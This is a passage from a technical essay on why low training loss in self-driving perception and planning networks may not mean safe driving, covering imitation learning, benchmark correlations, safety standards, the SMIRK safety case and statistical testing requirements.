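1. An expert drives, and a first network learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The network drives, and the software records the situations it reaches.
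3. The expert gives the correct action for each of these situations.
4. The team adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new network on the whole collection.

The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the network that does best on validation data. In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor first network doesn't fill the collection with situations a better one would never reach.

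After enough rounds, at least one of the networks satisfies the second bound, apart from a constant, with ε′ replaced by the lowest error that a single network of this type could achieve across all the situations collected. If no such network can handle them all, the guarantee is weak. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep networks generally don't have one, so the theorem suggests the method may work for them but doesn't guarantee it.

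Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A simple controller steered five times a second from a shrunken image of the game. When the controller learned only from a human player's laps, the kart kept falling off. More laps didn't help, because they were all alike and hardly ever showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, at one lap per round of training, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained on the expert's play often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger added examples of being stuck to the training data, with the correct way out.

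The third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, is closer to sign recognition. The program uses its guess for one letter to help read the next, but that guess doesn't change the image of the next letter. A program that treated each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. One that was given the correct previous letter during training got 83.6%, and one trained with DAgger got 85.5%. One would expect such a small gain when feedback is weak.

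DAgger is awkward to use on a real car because the car has to be allowed to make mistakes, and because people find it hard to give the correct steering angle when their steering has no effect on the car. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), who describe these problems in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, propose instead that a human driver swerves on purpose, within safe limits, while a second person rates each action from −1 to 1. The network learns to copy the good actions and avoid the bad ones. In simulated lane-following, this worked better than training on the good actions alone.

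The labelling problem hardly affects a sign recogniser, since a person can name the sign in a picture whatever the car was doing. Letting the car make mistakes is still dangerous, though a safety driver can reduce the risk. Tesla's search for hidden stop signs was close to a round of DAgger, because the images came from cars running the software that the team wanted to improve.

### Networks that predict well and drive badly

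Most evidence on how recorded-data scores relate to driving concerns networks that output steering or a path for the next few seconds. It doesn't carry over directly to a sign recogniser, because the output of these networks has a much stronger effect on what they see next. A steering error moves the car at once and changes the next picture, whereas a misread sign affects the car only if the planner acts on it, and the tracker or the map may correct it first. The gap between open-loop and closed-loop results is therefore probably smaller for a sign recogniser, but none of the studies below measured it.

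Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a range of networks to predict an expert's steering angle in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, then let them steer through two simulated towns. Prediction error was so weakly related to driving quality that a network with a fairly high error could drive well while one with a very low error drove catastrophically.

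One reason is that an average ignores the order of the errors. Suppose two networks each point the car one degree away from the correct direction at every step, so they have the same mean squared error. If one network's errors alternate between left and right, the car wobbles slightly. If the other's are always to the left and nothing corrects them, a car at 35 km/h drifts about 17 centimetres a second and is 1.7 metres off course after ten seconds.

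Codevilla and colleagues found that errors on pictures from side-facing cameras predicted driving performance better than errors on front-camera pictures. This makes sense if the side views resemble those from a car that has turned off course. Their proposed error measures, some of which ignore small steering errors, also correlated with driving performance more than 60% better than mean squared error did.

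Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on longer routes, with more measures of driving quality, and found an even weaker relation. They point out that merging left and merging right can be equally far from the recorded path even if one causes a collision. Recorded driving is also mostly uneventful, so an average over it reflects few emergencies. To address this, they give more weight to errors where the network is uncertain, and estimate that uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off. This improved the correlation by over 13%. However, the measure combines several kinds of error in proportions they tuned, so the gain could be smaller for other networks.

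Researchers could also compare the two kinds of test on real traffic using nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of recorded driving with its own simulator. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old drove better in the simulator than all the leading learned planners. A combination of rules and learning then beat 24 competitors in that year's nuPlan challenge. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, also found that learned planners did very well in open-loop tests but struggled in closed-loop ones. It notes that the simulated cars around the planner followed rules similar to the old planner's, which may have given the old planner an unfair advantage.

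*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more awkward result for open-loop testing. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and others showed that a simple network could match the leading open-loop scores on the nuScenes recordings using only the car's own speed and acceleration. It had no camera images, so it couldn't detect a stop sign or a pedestrian. It did well because most of the recorded driving was straightforward, and a car that has been going straight at a steady speed usually keeps doing so.

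Harder recordings show the weakness of this kind of network. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 800 real traffic scenes from 15 junctions in CARLA and tested five systems on some of them. A network that used only the car's past motion missed the recorded path by 8.36 metres on average and completed 1% of its drives. The three best systems, all of which used cameras, missed the path by about a metre.

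The five systems ranked similarly by path error and by driving, except among the best three. VAD had the lowest path error, 0.89 metres, but completed 35% of its drives, while UniAD had an error of 1.08 metres and completed 47%. Even this closed-loop test left out part of the feedback, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did.

### Scoring a plan for safety

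If distance from a human driver's path is a poor guide, a better one may be whether the planned path is safe. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, takes a system's plan for the next four seconds and simulates the car following it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable part of the road. If either is zero, the whole score is zero. The remaining terms measure time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A plan with a progress score of 0.8 and full marks for everything else scores 0.92, but the same plan would score zero if it led to a collision with NC = 0.

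Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each violation, such as 0.7 for running a red light and 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finishes the route but commits both of these violations scores 42 out of 100.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared published results from the two benchmarks. They found eight systems with a full set of scores:

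| System | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
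| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90. (A value of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.) Displacement error is the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. For seven systems with published displacement errors, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the driving score. Since a lower error is better, a perfect predictor would give −1. The seven pairs of figures printed in the paper give about −0.14 instead, but the relation is weak either way.

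The two correlations come from different sets of systems and different scoring rules, so they are not directly comparable. Three systems appear in both sets, and under both rules Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, followed by Hydra-MDP and then UniAD. Their NAVSIM scores rank them in the same order. Displacement error ranks them in reverse, with UniAD lowest at 0.73 metres, Hydra-MDP at 0.82 and Hydra-NeXt at 0.92. With only three systems, this could easily be luck.

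The full samples are small too. With eight systems, an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.98. With seven, an observed correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.88, which would make displacement error a good predictor, to 0.54, which would make it a misleading one. The systems also differ in their sensors, training data and network size. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that displacement errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving. It adds that progress in network design is hard to judge without consistent benchmarks.

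SafeDrive ranks third on NAVSIM but only fifth in driving. Excluding it would raise the correlation from 0.90 to 0.96. SafeDrive has the highest scores of all eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but Wang and colleagues argue that it is too cautious, and that in Bench2Drive this leads to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time.

Caution fits these figures poorly as an explanation, though it can hurt in traffic that reacts, where a car that never enters a gap may get stuck. According to the paper, the scoring rules behind the eight driving scores leave out the penalty for slow driving and relax the time limit. SafeDrive's progress score is also the third highest of the eight. Chance may account for part of the drop, because the same system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and SafeDrive is seven points behind Hydra-NeXt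 in fourth place. Other cars' reactions, which NAVSIM leaves out, may account for some of the rest. If a car cuts in sharply, a recorded vehicle behind it continues as before, while a simulated one may brake or swerve and create a new hazard.

Of the individual terms in the NAVSIM score, progress has a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while collision avoidance has only 0.45. All eight systems score between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions over four seconds, which leaves little difference to compare, so the lower correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant. Progress scores vary more, from 78.7 to 91.3. Multiplying just three terms (collision avoidance, staying on the road and progress) gives the same correlation of 0.90 as the full formula.

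### When a lower loss did mean fewer failures

Waymo's researchers found a much closer link between loss and driving performance. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks of the same basic design on 447,000 hours of human driving. The networks had between 900,000 and 118 million weights and predicted how the car and other road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The training loss was cross-entropy, as for the sign recogniser, but the correct answers were small recorded movements instead of sign names.

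As the researchers used more computing power for training, the loss followed a power law, falling by the same fraction with each doubling. They then briefly trained the networks to follow a given route and let them drive in 30-second simulations, in which some other road users repeated recorded movements and others reacted. Ten times a second, the software generated 128 possible paths, chose one close to the others, with some preference for paths that made more progress, and followed it for a tenth of a second. The number of failures also fell steadily with more computing power, towards a level that further increases would not reduce.

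A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Two of the three conditions measure how closely the car matches human driving, as the training loss does. That makes the link between loss and failures less surprising than it would be for collisions alone. The researchers also adjusted each network's preference for progress so that they all drove about equally assertively, which removed one difference that could have obscured the trend. The networks received a description of the scene from the perception system instead of camera images, so the study didn't test whether they could recognise a sign.

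Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weaker link because they compared networks that differed in design, size and training objective all at once. Wang and his co-authors go further and describe the Waymo study as showing that the link breaks down between designs, which it can't show because it tested only one design.

Another study of scale found that the open-loop and closed-loop trends diverged. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on collections of between 10,000 and 4 million recorded examples. On 1,300 test recordings, the displacement error fell along a power law:

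error ∝ (number of examples)^−0.188

Each doubling of the data therefore cut the error by about 12%. In 100 simulated drives, the scores for navigation and efficiency also rose steadily. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Obedience to traffic rules improved overall, but unevenly. Zheng and colleagues point out that the loss contained no term for the rules, so the network had to learn them from pictures and recorded paths.

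They also suggest that small errors in the path eventually stop mattering for safety in most situations, so a better mix of data may help more than a larger dataset. For one rare type of lane change, raising the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836 while keeping the dataset the same size cut the displacement error by 33%. They measured this gain only in open-loop tests. They acknowledge that the recorded and simulated tests did not cover the same conditions, so part of the divergence may come from the choice of scenes.

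Closed-loop averages can also hide weaknesses. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained by imitation drove better in simulation as their training data grew, with gains levelling off at about 20,000 scenes. The researchers then used simple classifiers to test what the networks' internal signals showed about where nearby vehicles would go. In near-collisions, information about the relevant vehicle often appeared too late. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed random vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier.

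### Why these results can all be true

The second bound shows how loss can predict driving performance within one design but fail to predict it between designs. Suppose a network's error rate in the situations the car's own driving leads to is k times its error rate on recordings, so that ε′ = kε. The bound then becomes u · T · k · ε. For simplicity, suppose the actual extra cost equals this bound, with u = 5 and T = 100.

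| | Error rate on recordings (ε) | k | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.001 | 10 | 5 |
| Larger version of A | 0.0005 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Design B | 0.002 | 1 | 1 |

Enlarging A halves both its error rate and its extra cost, much as loss and failures fell together at Waymo. B still drives best, despite having the highest error rate on recordings. Open-loop results therefore predict driving well among versions of A, but they rank A and B in the wrong order. The example assumes that k and u stay the same as a network grows. This is plausible if the network's design and training method don't change, but it isn't guaranteed.

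Wide gaps in quality are easier to predict than narrow ones, as with the detectors that Schreier's team compared. In DriveE2E, path error identified the worst driver but did not rank the best three correctly. The driving scores of the eight systems in the NAVSIM comparison ranged widely, from 46 to 89. NAVSIM also checks directly for some of the events that lower a driving score, such as collisions.

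The slowdown in safety gains that Zheng's team found has a different explanation. If a car has half a metre to spare on each side, reducing its average path error from 20 centimetres to 10 lowers the loss but prevents few collisions. Waymo counts too little progress as failure, and navigation and efficiency kept improving in Zheng's simulations, so the two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

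For a sign recogniser, k is probably close to 1, because a sign looks much the same to a car that misread the previous one. A team can check this by labelling signs from two sets of drives, one with a person at the wheel and one with the car driving itself. If the recogniser misreads 20 of 10,000 signs when a person drives and 60 of 10,000 when the car drives itself, k is about 3, and a test set recorded by human drivers understates the car's error rate by that factor. Both sets have to cover the same roads in similar weather, or the ratio will also include ordinary distribution shift.

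## Who makes the connection, and how they check it

A team can measure how much worse its recogniser reads signs when the car drives itself, but only if someone knows the difference matters and pays for the labels. People in different jobs, often at different companies, make decisions like this. For each group, the table lists the decisions that connect the training loss to the task reward, and the error that a wrong decision causes.

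| Who | Decision | Error if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-law and labelling experts | Which signs share a class, and which label is correct | The network learns wrong answers and still has a low loss |
| Machine-learning engineers | Which data and loss to use, and which trained network to keep | The network with the best score makes the more dangerous mistakes |
| Planner and system engineers | What the car does at each probability, and which other parts back up the recogniser | The car acts badly on correct probabilities |
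| Safety assessors | How much risk is acceptable, and what evidence is enough | The car goes into service with a hazard that nobody tested |
| Regulators | What a manufacturer must show before and after selling the car | Cars pass a test that has little to do with safe driving |

Even skilled labellers can produce worse labels than they are capable of. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors with labels that three retinal specialists had settled by adjudication than with labels from their majority vote. Hoss notes that test teams commonly write down how to label objects but may not document the human checks on label quality.

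The engineers who train the network face choices that can't be made from the loss alone. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, five networks reach the minimum accuracy for each of ten object classes, but each does better on one particular class. Someone has to decide which class matters most, and the answer may differ between town and countryside.

Safety assessors have a harder task than they had with human drivers. A traffic code can require drivers to approach a junction with care and leave them to judge how much is enough. With a network, people have to set the acceptable risk while they design the system. They can do this by comparing it with an existing system, following a standard, or asking users and experts.

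### Working a requirement down to the recogniser

Suppose the assessors accept at most one dangerous missed stop in 10 million miles. The car passes one stop sign per mile, and there is crossing traffic at 1 in 100 of the stops it misses. All these figures are illustrative. Over 10 million miles, the car can miss 100 stop signs, because on average only one of those misses will be dangerous. The tolerable miss rate is therefore

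100 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 100,000 stop signs

Now suppose engineers test the car on n independent stop signs and see no misses. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, they need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 stop signs, all read correctly. The images in the German benchmark's test set show 421 signs of all kinds. Even if every one were a stop sign and the network read them all correctly, the result would only show that the miss rate is below about 0.7%, some 700 times the tolerable rate. Driving past the same sign every morning in the same weather adds little evidence, because the encounters aren't independent.

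To pass this test reliably, the car has to be much better than the requirement. A car that misses exactly 1 in 100,000 signs would get through 300,000 without a miss only 5% of the time. A car that misses 1 in 1,000,000 would do so 74% of the time. If the engineers want to allow one miss, they need to test the car on about 474,000 signs.

The result also depends on traffic counts, which come from outside machine learning. If crossing traffic is present at 1 in 20 missed stops instead of 1 in 100, the tolerable miss rate drops to 1 in 500,000 and the test needs 1.5 million signs.

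This miss rate applies to the whole car, so system engineers still have to divide it among the parts. Suppose a map catches 95% of the stop signs that the recogniser misses. The recogniser may then miss 1 in 5,000, which the engineers can verify with 15,000 signs. Showing that the map is 95% complete takes only another 59 signs if its errors are independent of the recogniser's. If the errors might be related, as they are at roadworks, the engineers have to check the map at 59 signs that the recogniser missed. Finding those at a rate of 1 in 5,000 takes about 300,000 signs, so dividing the miss rate no longer reduces the testing. The smaller test therefore depends on assuming independence, and someone has to justify that assumption.

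### What the standards cover

Several standards divide this work by the cause of the danger. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for a car's electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 deals with danger from a system that has no fault but doesn't perform well enough. If low sun washes out a stop sign and the car drives past it, every part may have worked as designed. ISO 21448 doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so a team that followed only this standard would not have to consider signs altered on purpose.

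Under ISO 21448, engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and look for the conditions that trigger them, such as glare or heavy rain. If the risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use. They then test it in known hazardous situations and search for new ones, which they add to the known set. They continue until they judge the remaining risk small enough. According to Hoss and colleagues, an early version of the standard covered only driver assistance and stated that it was probably not sufficient for more automated cars.

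Hoss and his co-authors also explain why ISO 26262 fits learned perception badly. It assumes that engineers can specify everything the system should do, but nobody can fully specify what a stop sign looks like. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, addresses this problem. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional parts of a car's software. With learned components, the focus of safety work moves from the program code to the data and tools. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says engineers should derive the AI requirements from sources including the range of inputs the system will meet and any weaknesses found in operation.

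None of this shows how the figure of 1 in 100,000 was calculated. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this assumption is false for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under stated conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

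UL 4600 instead centres on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lists claims that the manufacturer should support but leaves the choice of tests largely open. This is sensible while the field has no agreed tests for perception, but it means two companies can support the same claim with very different evidence, so the outcome depends heavily on the assessor.

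### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build a safety case for a single learned component. For a sign recogniser, its six stages could look like this:

1. **Scope.** Safety engineers state what the car needs from the recogniser, without mentioning networks or metrics. For example, it must identify every stop sign that applies to the car's lane by the time the car is 45 metres away.
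2. **Safety requirements.** Safety and machine-learning engineers translate this into measurable limits on errors, and into conditions such as rain or dusk in which the limits must hold. The limits should be stricter for misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 than for misreading it as 30.
3. **Data.** The team specifies which images it needs and collects three separate sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification.
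4. **Training.** Developers train candidate networks, choose one and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen network on images that the developers have never seen, and look for realistic ways to make it fail.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the car, test the whole system in driving scenarios and plan for the errors they expect the network to make.

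At the end of each stage, the team writes down why the evidence supports the safety claim. After a failure, the team may have to return to any earlier stage, even the requirements.

The data stage shows how quickly the work grows. Hawkins and colleagues consider 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

The German test set has fewer images than that, and all of them show signs in daylight. Hawkins and his co-authors accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, and ask developers to explain why the gaps don't matter. People choose which conditions to list, and this list leaves out a dirty lens and a stop sign on the side of a bus.

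Mathematical proof can replace some of the testing, but proofs, like test results, are hard to relate to performance on the road. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's answer for one image stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Such a proof is little help in predicting how the network will classify the sign in rain.

### A braking system with a published safety case

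*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator, and publishes the complete safety case along with the software. When radar detects an object on a collision course, a network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, the monitor, rejects images that look unlike the training data. The operational design domain is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

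The argument starts with a rule for the whole vehicle, which must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From the "if", the team derived a requirement to identify pedestrians once the radar puts the collision less than four seconds away. From the "only if", it derived a requirement to reject objects that don't resemble the training data, because braking for nothing can also kill. The team then set numerical limits for the network. Engineers from a company that had played no part in developing it checked them on about 209,000 new images:

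| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone made too many false detections. The monitor solved this by rejecting all the cubes and pyramids that stood in for other objects, but it also made the system miss nearly 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. With the monitor, the system stayed within all three limits.

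The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in every one. It also passed 25 variations with slightly different speeds and distances. Even if these 50 runs were a random sample of its operating conditions, passing them all would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. In two of the original 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second, because the pedestrian started only 20 metres away and was running towards it. Both runs count as passes because the rule requires the car only to brake, even if it doesn't avoid the collision.

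The safety case traces each claim about the network back to the rule for the vehicle, but the numbers don't come from that rule. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in their own tests that it was workable. The stop-sign calculation works down from a tolerable number of accidents, but nobody did that here.

Another problem is that the system meets the 7% limit on misses only on average. The verification images showed three human figures in about equal numbers: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the monitor caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. About 31,000 images showed him at that range, so the published counts imply that the full system missed him in at least 8% of them, which is above the limit. The safety case identifies children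 as the most troublesome group and shows that the system meets the limits for them.

The development images included no construction workers, so the monitor probably did what its designers wanted by rejecting something unfamiliar. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so one such mistake could stop it from braking for that person at all.

A fourth requirement has a smaller discrepancy. As written, it allows the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the team checked its results against a limit of 3%. The full system did so in 2.3% of sequences, which meets only the looser limit. Outsiders can find problems like these because the team published its counts, which is a good argument for open safety cases.

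### Europe's test for speed-limit assistance

European regulators have set a test that is closer to driving than an image benchmark, though for a less demanding task. Intelligent speed assistance shows the driver the current speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car when it goes faster. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, requires a test drive of 400 kilometres on public roads. Urban roads, other non-urban roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% of it must be in darkness. The score is

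(distance with the correct limit / total distance) × 100%

The system must score at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. It can use a camera, a map or both, and is scored only on whether it determines the correct speed limit.

A separate test checks whether the system can respond to new signs, such as those at roadworks. Testers put up at least three different speed-limit signs that are not in the car's map, and the car must show the right limit within two seconds of passing each one. At 50 km/h, that is up to 28 metres beyond the sign, which is acceptable for a speed display but would be far too late for a stop sign.

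Measuring by distance makes sense because a misread limit matters for as long as it applies. But it gives little weight to short stretches where speed matters most. If a 400-kilometre route includes 20 school zones of 300 metres each and the system gets all of them wrong, it can still score 98.5%, because the zones total only 6 kilometres. Showing 80 in a 30 zone also counts the same as showing 30 in an 80 zone.

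The requirements apply only to signs that are undamaged and uncovered, in weather that doesn't affect visibility. The European Commission describes the system as best-effort assistance and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit. A self-driving car has no such driver, so we can learn little from a 90% score about whether its sign reading is good enough.

To see how the systems work in practice, the Commission required manufacturers to report how often drivers switch them off or override the limit. The first figures were due in July 2024. These figures don't directly measure accuracy, because a driver may override a correct limit in order to speed, or a wrong one after reading the sign.

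### Where expertise falls short

Even when competent people make all these decisions, a low loss may not lead to good driving, partly because competent people overlook hazards. The first specification for SMIRK, for example, omitted the requirements to identify pedestrians regardless of their size and appearance. The team added them only after a formal inspection, in which reviewers read the document separately and then compared their findings.

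Borg and his co-authors also used the separate findings to estimate how many problems the reviewers had missed, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so her 15 are probably about half of all the problems, and the total is about 30. Together the two found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss problems independently. If they trained in the same field and share a blind spot, they will miss the same problems and the estimate will be too low.

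Gaps also open up between teams. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct, and leaves the safety case for the whole system to show this. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly relies on earlier work. Each document is reasonable on its own, but a company can follow both without anyone checking that the component's requirements are correct.

Teams can also use the same words for different things. Suppose the recogniser team reports that the recogniser misses 1 in 1,000 stop signs, counting only signs in clear view, but the planner team takes this as the rate for all stop signs. If leaves or vans hide 1% of signs and the recogniser misses all of those, the true rate is about 11 in 1,000. SMIRK's developers had similar confusion over "false positives". Their scoring rule counted a detection as false if the box around the pedestrian was much too large or too small,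 even though braking would have been correct. They spent a lot of time agreeing on what the term meant, and recommend internal training on it.

Fear of liability can widen the gaps. The companies involved in SMIRK were so reluctant to be named in anything that might imply responsibility that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what, even though the system will never run in a real car. The problem may grow as carmakers buy larger models from suppliers. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles, and asks what the suppliers of such models owe to the safety specialists who have to vouch for the car's safety.

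Even a correct requirement can go out of date. European manufacturers must keep speed-limit assistance reliable for at least 14 years after they build the car, but they have to provide free data updates only for the first seven. A driver who doesn't pay for updates after that may have a map that no longer matches the roads. Test results can go out of date too. If a company changes its network every month, a test on 300,000 stop signs applies strictly only to the version it tested. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update to a system already in service. The standards are also changing. The 2025 survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* lists more than 30 ISO documents in preparation, on subjects from driver assistance to virtual testing.

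### Catching the errors that experts miss

Defenders of the expert-led approach can reply that the experts don't need to get everything right in advance, because they can release the system gradually, watch it while it runs and learn from incidents.

A runtime monitor checks the network's output during driving and makes the car do something safe if the output looks wrong. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor for cases where a network gives a wrong answer without any sign of trouble. FAME compares the system's behaviour with formally written rules, triggers a safe response if the system breaks them, and keeps a log for later inspection. This approach is attractive because engineers can check a small set of rules much more thoroughly than a large network.

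How much this helps depends on what information the monitor has. If glare has wiped out a stop sign, a monitor that sees only the same image can detect the glare but not the sign. It can still slow the car down, but this causes many unnecessary delays on sunny days. Other monitors check the assumptions behind the safety case. In an example from Hawkins and his co-authors, engineers have tested a pedestrian detector only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. This works only for assumptions that someone has written down, and only if there is a driver to take over. SMIRK shows that a monitor can also create a new danger, so it needs the same testing as the network it protects.

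Releasing software in stages limits the harm from errors nobody caught. A company can start with a test track, then run the new software in "shadow mode" on public roads, where it processes real camera images while a person or an older system drives. Shadow mode can safely collect data on 300,000 stop signs. But it is an open-loop test, so it can't show how the new software would handle situations its own driving would create.

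The next step is to let a few cars drive with the new software and halt the release at the first missed stop sign. If there is crossing traffic at 1 in 100 missed stops, the first miss has a 1% chance of being dangerous. The company can expand the release as the cars pass more signs without a miss. After 3,000 signs, it can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, and after 30,000 signs, that it is below 1 in 10,000. This is a strong argument for gradual release, but it assumes that someone notices the first miss. A car that overlooks a stop sign doesn't record the mistake, so the company needs a map, a safety driver or a later review of the video to detect it.

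Incident reports have the same limitation, and they are most useful when they include events that did no harm. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and just meets the requirement. It will miss about ten stop signs a week, but only one miss every ten weeks will be dangerous. If a faulty update doubles the miss rate, the weekly count rises to about 20, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 weeks. A company that records every missed stop sign could notice the fault within a week or two. If it records only the dangerous misses, it will see one every five weeks instead of every ten, and may need a year or more to notice the fault.

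## Training the network on the driving objective itself

The checks described so far leave the training loss unchanged and rely on people to find and correct cases where a low loss doesn't lead to good driving. A team can also change what training optimises. It can weight errors in the loss by how serious they are, score the planner's decisions, train one network to copy human driving, or train that network on a driving reward. Each approach automates one more choice that people would otherwise make, but also requires them to make a new one.

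### Putting the costs into the loss

Ordinary training penalises all misclassifications equally, whatever their effect on the task, as *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020) points out. The simplest remedy is a loss with a separate cost for each kind of mistake, the idea behind *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (2020). One version is

L_C(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ [ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + Σ_{k≠yᵢ} C(yᵢ, k) · ln(1 − p(k | xᵢ; θ)) ]

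where C(y, k) is the cost of reading sign y as sign k. The second term grows when the network gives probability to an expensive wrong answer. Suppose a picture shows a stop sign, and the cost is 10 for reading it as a 60 km/h limit and 1 for reading it as a give-way sign. If the network gives 0.6 to "stop", 0.3 to "60" and 0.1 to "give way", the picture adds 4.18 to the total. If the last two probabilities are the other way round, it adds 1.92. The plain loss is 0.51 in both cases.

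Someone has to set the costs, and the 43 German classes require 43 × 42 = 1,806 of them. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) leaves the costs to the user and bases its own on potential fines and vehicle damage. Gao and colleagues graded severity somewhat inconsistently. They treated reading a German stop sign as "go right" as harmless, but in a second collection they rated reading a stop sign as "front or right" as a minor error. They also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to weight the votes of their three networks, given the severity grades and the networks' past errors. The combination using its weights was the more accurate of the two compared earlier, but it also had more severe errors.

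A team must also avoid counting the costs twice. Suppose the only answers are "stop" and "other", and the team multiplies the loss by 1,000 for stop signs and by 10 for other signs. For pictures with a true chance q of showing a stop sign, the weighted loss is lowest at

p = 1000q / (1000q + 10(1 − q))

If q is 2%, the network's output is 67%. The output passes 50% when q passes 0.99%, so the planner can stop whenever "stop" is the top choice. But if the planner keeps its old threshold of about 1%, it will stop at any sign with q above about 0.01%.

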